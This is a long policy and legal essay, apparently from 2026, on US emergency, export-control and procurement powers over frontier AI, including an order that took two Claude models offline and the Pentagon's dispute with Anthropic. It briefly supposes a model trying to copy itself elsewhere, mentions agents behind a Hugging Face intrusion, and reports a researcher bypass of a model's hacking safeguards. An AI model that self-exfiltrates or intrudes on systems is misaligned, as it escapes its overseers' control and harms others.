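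So declaring an emergency does not give the words of an existing law a new meaning. But the Supreme Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and it did not decide whether either emergency was real. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency in March 2026, a month after losing the case. According to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration also imposed replacement tariffs within hours, under Section 122 of the trade laws. The ruling still constrained the administration, because Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. But it came about a year after the first tariffs, by which time the government had collected more than $130 billion. The government can repay money, but if a court took a year to rule on the release of a dangerous model, its decision might come too late to prevent the harm.

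### If a president declared an AI emergency

Suppose an American company is training a model in a Texas data centre, and its engineers find signs that the model is trying to copy itself elsewhere. The president declares a national emergency. A court would probably not question the declaration, but the declaration alone would not stop the training. The president would have to name a statute that allows the government to halt it.

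IEEPA fits a halt better than it fitted tariffs in one respect, because it expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But it also requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and a foreign interest in the property, and the danger in this case comes from an American model in an American building. Government lawyers might point to the company's foreign shareholders or customers, but using a small foreign stake to control a domestic computation would stretch the statute. IEEPA is better suited to the fear that a rival state will gain a decisive lead than to that of losing control of a model at home.

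It could do more to restrict access. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a president could make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or make foreign developers take security measures before selling in the United States. President Biden took a step in this direction in 2023. He used the emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015 to order rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one might be training a powerful model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the hacking emergency is still in force.

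IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The government could argue that weights are purely functional, since they direct a computer and no human can read them. A hosted model's written answers look much more like information. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of these exemptions.

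Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation in a national emergency, if this is necessary for national security or defence. It requires no foreign connection. Many computers arguably qualify, but the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, because Congress had in mind enemy aircraft navigating by American radio signals. Servers that send data through optical fibre may therefore fall outside the definition. A neighbouring provision covers communication by wire, but it requires war or the threat of war. Bullock and colleagues think a president is unlikely to use section 706 for AI, and they cannot say whether courts would allow it.

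The president would find it even harder to justify halting all frontier training in the country. Neither statute mentions AI, and the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to tariffs would presumably require clearer statutory language before letting a president shut down an industry. Their view might not prevail, since the other six justices did not rely on the doctrine in the tariff case and the main dissent would have relaxed it in foreign affairs. Export control law, which does not depend on a declared emergency, may be the easier way to restrict access.

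A president could also claim power directly from the Constitution. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 opinion piece, urged the president to declare an emergency and place nonvoting government directors on the boards of AI companies. It distinguished *Youngstown* by arguing that steel did not threaten the existence of the state. It also argued that the directors would gather intelligence and leave the companies in private hands. That is a milder intrusion than Truman's, but the issue in *Youngstown* was whether the president could act without authority from Congress, not whether steel was dangerous, and a declaration under the National Emergencies Act makes available only powers that Congress has already enacted. The article's fallback, that a president could ignore the Supreme Court in a true emergency as Lincoln had defied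 its chief justice in 1861, does not rely on law at all.

### Governors and AI emergencies

A governor might find it easier to close the Texas data centre. The Cato Institute pointed out in October 2026 that many state emergency statutes cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also let the governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the wording may be broad enough to cover an out-of-control model. A governor who can suspend regulatory statutes may also be able to waive the state's AI safety rules during an emergency.

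Covid-19 led several states to limit governors' emergency powers. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that an emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. They also let the legislature end a declaration by simple majority without the governor's signature, a power Congress lost in *Chadha*. Legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed their own limits. All these changes came after governors had used the powers, and the Cato Institute thinks the timing made the changes needlessly partisan.

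It therefore recommends that states write rules for AI emergencies now. To declare one, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own unexamined warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property or suspending unrelated statutes.

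The Cato Institute answers the objection that emergencies require speed by saying that none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours. This is convincing for the legislative vote and the expiry date, which come later, but less so for the independent finding. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and an outside body might well have taken longer. A state could let the governor order a brief halt at once and require the finding only for a longer one. The proposals offer less protection against a mistaken waiver. A ban on suspending "unrelated" statutes would still let a governor suspend an AI safety law, and a dangerous model could be in use for two weeks before the legislature had to vote.

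## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's frontier models without declaring an emergency. It used export control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. Officials can apply that law to a single company by private letter. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours and restored public access nineteen days later. Since then officials have often asked AI companies for restraint without ordering it, which leaves the companies much less to challenge.

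### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

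On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. At least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday morning the administration tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

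The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

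Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

### The dispute over the danger

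In his letter, Lutnick named a risk but gave no evidence for it. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn and based on a copy of the letter, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a fuller public case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the control.

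Anthropic had already given its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

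The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since Anthropic pointed to what the bypass had produced and officials worried about what a better bypass might release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says that if people can easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 may pose risks large enough to prompt intervention if any other technology posed them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not considered national security threats because they were below the level of Mythos. If that was the test, Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models could not have reassured the government.

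The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what Amazon's researchers had found. The company reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but outsiders also doubted the government's case. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

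A worse bypass may still exist. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

It is also unclear who ignored whom. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected. A Lawfare commentary faults Anthropic for dismissing officials' concerns, and cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and the company had declined. Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to act and Anthropic's claim that it saw no proper evidence could both be true, since a company may well refuse to withdraw a product if nobody has shown it evidence of the danger.

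The government's motives are also in dispute. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindication. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling out the company.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In a letter of 26 June, which Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in addressing the risks and wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The organisations he listed, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. The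 government could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name, which it could not do with the general public.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

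The company also gave undertakings. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists a promise to detect and address security risks proactively, and Spencer Fane adds cooperation on the release of future models and the reporting of malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is more specific. It promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards;
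- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- dedicate staff and computing power to joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much of it resulted from the order. The company had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

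Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no process. A change of circumstances could mean almost anything, so Anthropic had no assurance that the controls would stay lifted.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through detailed regulations.

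BIS usually publishes rules that list the controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. According to Just Security, the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

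Lutnick cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows BIS to require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But a danger from a few countries does not obviously justify a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer in California. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so most of the order's added effect fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. However, a spy could open an account from an allied country, which is an argument for wider controls. Harvard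 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

The harder problem is whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas who shows a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled chip has therefore exported the design to China. But a foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives answers and never sees the model's weights.

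Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The second is dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and detailed help with a cyberattack might qualify. The third option, controlling any use of the model by a foreigner, is the broadest and the hardest to defend.

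Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. The Harvard essay could draw on the letter's text, which weakened the theory about the models' answers because Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement on the two models and named no controlled item that their answers might help someone build. That left the theory about access, but BIS had explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

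The government could reply that access lets technology leak. A foreign laboratory can put many questions to a model and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic has often complained of this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Sharing object code is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers a deemed export.

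BIS's past positions also count against the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on the agency's website. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

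Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than his word "plausible" suggests. He meant that the government had a real statute to cite. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and said that a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The Harvard essay has the better argument on whether the statute covers what Lutnick did with it, because the Supreme Court had refused in the tariff case, a few months earlier, to find a major new power in the general words of an old law. But no court ever ruled on the Anthropic order.

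### Who checked the decision

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal agreement (S&P Global, 2026). BIS could therefore close a model to all foreigners with fewer checks than it needs to approve a single shipment.

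Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had carried out that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, though they may have formed that view only after the order. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, which left little time to evaluate the report.

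Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and other officials to ask what standard makes a model dangerous enough to restrict, which agencies decide, how a company can challenge a decision, and how officials tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

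The only known legal challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

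A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open. The order lasted eighteen days, too short for most litigation, and with no judgment against it, BIS can send the same kind of letter again.

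### Voluntary review, with an order in reserve

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out a licensing system for AI. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework. Developers would be able to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

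Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick's licence requirement was still consistent with the executive order, because the disclaimer covers only section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Section 5 also says that the executive order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. Section 3(c) therefore stops officials from citing the executive order as their authority for a licensing system, but they can still cite other legal authority.

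The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler about this at the hearing. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any developer tempted to skip the voluntary review was now aware of them. After that answer, a developer could reasonably expect that declining the review might lead to a compulsory control.

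On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the control on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and called it a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. Both companies were then supplying a new model to partners known to the government, but only Anthropic had received an order, a letter imposing a licence requirement, which it could show a judge.

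The 1 August deadline that Executive Order 14409 set for the voluntary framework passed without any public announcement. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the companies agreed to a framework that the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described some of its contents using sources and press reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Several officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge. Developers' own employees would have limited access to a model while the government examines it. Open-weight models appear to be left out, even though no one can recall them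 once they are released.

Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, said that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A company that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether the scheme covers its next model. The secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether officials apply the scheme evenly.

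### The request to pause work on encryption

By the autumn, officials were asking for restraint in research as well as releases. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to the Associated Press report *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, published in Arab News, the agency called this a "significant threat". But in a second statement, issued with two other government bodies, it said the threat was not yet "immediate and widespread".

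The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

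The companies issued a joint statement on 5 December. In the version published by Anthropic (2026), they say that they found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. They say they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They do not mention a request or a pause, but they argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

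News organisations disagree on whether the companies stopped testing encryption. Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), reported that the joint statement appeared to confirm the tests were continuing. Reuters reported the opposite the next day. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays the Reuters account that Google had nearly halted such work in November, Anthropic's had been on hold since October and OpenAI had also paused. Both reports could be right if the companies still test new models before release but have stopped looking for new attacks. Reuters has the stronger evidence because it relied on people familiar with the matter, while AFP inferred its conclusion from a general defence of research.

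Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The forum user interstice (2026), who copied the article to LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the agency has been deciding on releases in private, even though the executive order it operates under disclaims any mandatory preclearance.

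### When a request works like an order

The requests differ from the June order on each of the five questions.

| Question | The June order | The requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary | Formally the company, after officials have told it what they want |
| On what trigger? | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published evidence | No published test; officials' concern is enough |
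| What measures? | A licence requirement for foreign access, which ended all access | Early testing, staged release and, reportedly, a pause in research |
| Who reviews? | No other department; a court could have, but the case ended first | Nobody outside the talks, unless Congress investigates |
| How do they end? | The secretary withdrew the order, but may reimpose it | When officials are satisfied, or the company stops complying |

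The order scores badly, but it gave outsiders something they could challenge. Lutnick had to cite legal provisions, and within days lawyers were explaining why they might not apply. Legion could sue because a government order had cut off its access. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no such order to challenge, because officially OpenAI had chosen to release its product slowly.

The government can also request things it has no power to order. Export law might let BIS keep foreign employees away from cryptography research, but it is much harder to see how it could stop American mathematicians from working on a problem inside an American company. If the laboratories did pause that work at the NSA's request, they did something the Commerce Department probably could not have ordered under the powers it used in June.

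A company can agree to a request without being coerced. A developer that discovers a weakness in widely used encryption has good reasons to limit who sees it, and may lack the classified knowledge needed to judge who else could exploit it. Requests also leave companies room to bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic could publicly argue against slowing research, whereas ignoring Lutnick's letter would have exposed Anthropic to prosecution. But companies know that a refusal can lead to an order. Anthropic turned down a request on the morning of 12 June, had a deadline by early afternoon and received an order before the evening. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded companies of this risk in December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "critical" that they act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the "White House Accord".

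American courts sometimes treat pressure as an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a state commission had in effect censored books by sending distributors "advice" backed by a threat of prosecution. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone else's speech. Publishing a mathematical result is speech, so researchers might try this argument against the NSA. But they would have to prove a threat, and the conversations that might contain one are secret. Their employers know what officials said, but have good reason to stay on good terms with the agencies that may review their next model.

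Congress could reduce the advantage officials get from asking a company to act instead of ordering it to. It could require them to put any request to withhold a model or stop research in writing, name the legal power they would use if the company refused, and set a date on which the request lapses. A classified copy could go to the intelligence committees. Officials could still telephone a developer in the first hours of a crisis, but after a few days they would have to say whether they had the legal power to compel it.

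## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026, more than three months before the export order, the US government pressed Anthropic to remove safety limits. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and two courts reached opposite results on whether it could. The demand resembled an emergency waiver because the government invoked national security to have a safety rule set aside. But the rule belonged to a private company, and the Pentagon wanted it removed permanently.

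### From the ultimatum to the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

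In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

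The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. According to Quartz, no American company had received one before. On 4 March, the day the designation letters arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

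### Who decides what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that a contract should not let Anthropic's executives, whom voters did not choose, forbid something the law allows. Under this argument, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and the president and the officers under him decide how to do it. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The department objected to a supplier having the final say over those limits.

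The Pentagon also worried that a commander facing an attack might not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to make such a call in real time. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

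Anthropic's argument is partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that legislators wrote the existing law before AI changed what a government can do with information about its citizens, so a use could be lawful even though Congress never considered it. The company accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

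Each side has a good answer to part of the other's case. A private company is a poor substitute for a legislature, and it could abandon its limits as freely as it adopted them. But a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about when a product fails, and an aircraft maker that refuses to certify a plane for a manoeuvre is not generally seen as taking over the air force's authority. This comparison supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, which is based mainly on a judgement about what the law should say.

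The Pentagon has apparently accepted similar limits from a competitor. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, the Pentagon can evidently work with a supplier that has them, but if Amodei was right, the Pentagon accepted the wording because it would not restrict what the military could do.

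### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act gives the president two main ways to direct private industry, and neither requires a declared emergency.

The government can use a priority order to make a company accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before its other orders. If a factory has promised its next 1,000 batteries to a carmaker and the army places a priority order for 400, the army gets its batteries first. The government can also use an allocation to decide how an industry divides up materials, services or facilities. It might order data centre owners to reserve a fifth of their chips for defence work. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is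 scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

Presidents have used the Act well beyond wartime. The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists its use for Covid-19 supplies, baby formula during the 2022 shortage, food and water for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and electricity and gas for California's utilities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used it to make developers share safety test results with the government.

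Whether the Defense Production Act could have given the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude depends on what the order demanded. Ordering Claude Gov on its existing terms would have been an ordinary use of the Act, but ordering the same model without the two contractual bans would have been a new one. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel it to make a product it considered unsafe. The most ambitious order would have required Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. A company can object to an order if the terms are unreasonable or if it does not already make the product the government wants. A retrained model looks very much like a new product.

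The middle option raises the closest legal question. The two bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. The government would therefore have wanted the same software on different terms, and could have argued that a power to make a company accept an order includes some power over the order's conditions. Dodge expected the government to lose because the demand seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". Allocation would have helped even less. It can secure scarce computing power, but the Pentagon already had Claude and lacked only permission for the banned uses.

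### What the two supply chain laws require

Hegseth instead used two procurement laws that Congress wrote mainly with foreign adversaries in mind. The first, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, section 4713 of the law on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the secretary exclude a supplier, but they define the danger differently.

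| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What must the secretary find? | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest if the supplier gets no chance to respond first |
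| Which court reviews it? | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| What happened? | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Neither designation had an end date, whereas the Defense Production Act has a sunset clause. The section 4713 notice keeps the exclusion in force "until modified or terminated in writing by" the secretary, as quoted in Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026).

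### Indispensable and dangerous at once

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other, since the Defense Production Act is for things the country's defence needs, while a supply chain designation is for things it must get rid of. The Pentagon added to this impression by telling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using the model on defence work. It also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

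Michael replied on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms stopped weapons developers, who are part of the Pentagon's supply chain, from using Claude for weapons development or managing a battlefield. He said that if the military and its suppliers cannot use a company's product for what they need, "they're a risk to our supply chain." The limits he described are much wider than the two at issue in court, and the court record shows that Anthropic had offered to drop most of the others. In May he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because its ability to find and repair software flaws concerned the whole government.

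The general argument is sound even if Michael overstated the limits. An army with only one ammunition supplier has much to fear from a clause that lets the supplier refuse delivery. The army could sensibly either compel delivery or find another supplier. An immediate ban followed by months of continued use can also make sense, because replacing software takes time.

But the reply works only if the risk is that a supplier will withhold something. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to believe that a supplier might secretly corrupt its software. If the Pentagon believed this about Anthropic, forcing the company to supply more software would have been reckless. So the charge of inconsistency is strong against the designation under section 3252 and much weaker against the one under section 4713, which covers a supplier that openly restricts its product.

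### The spring rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the 2018 act requires challengers to file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

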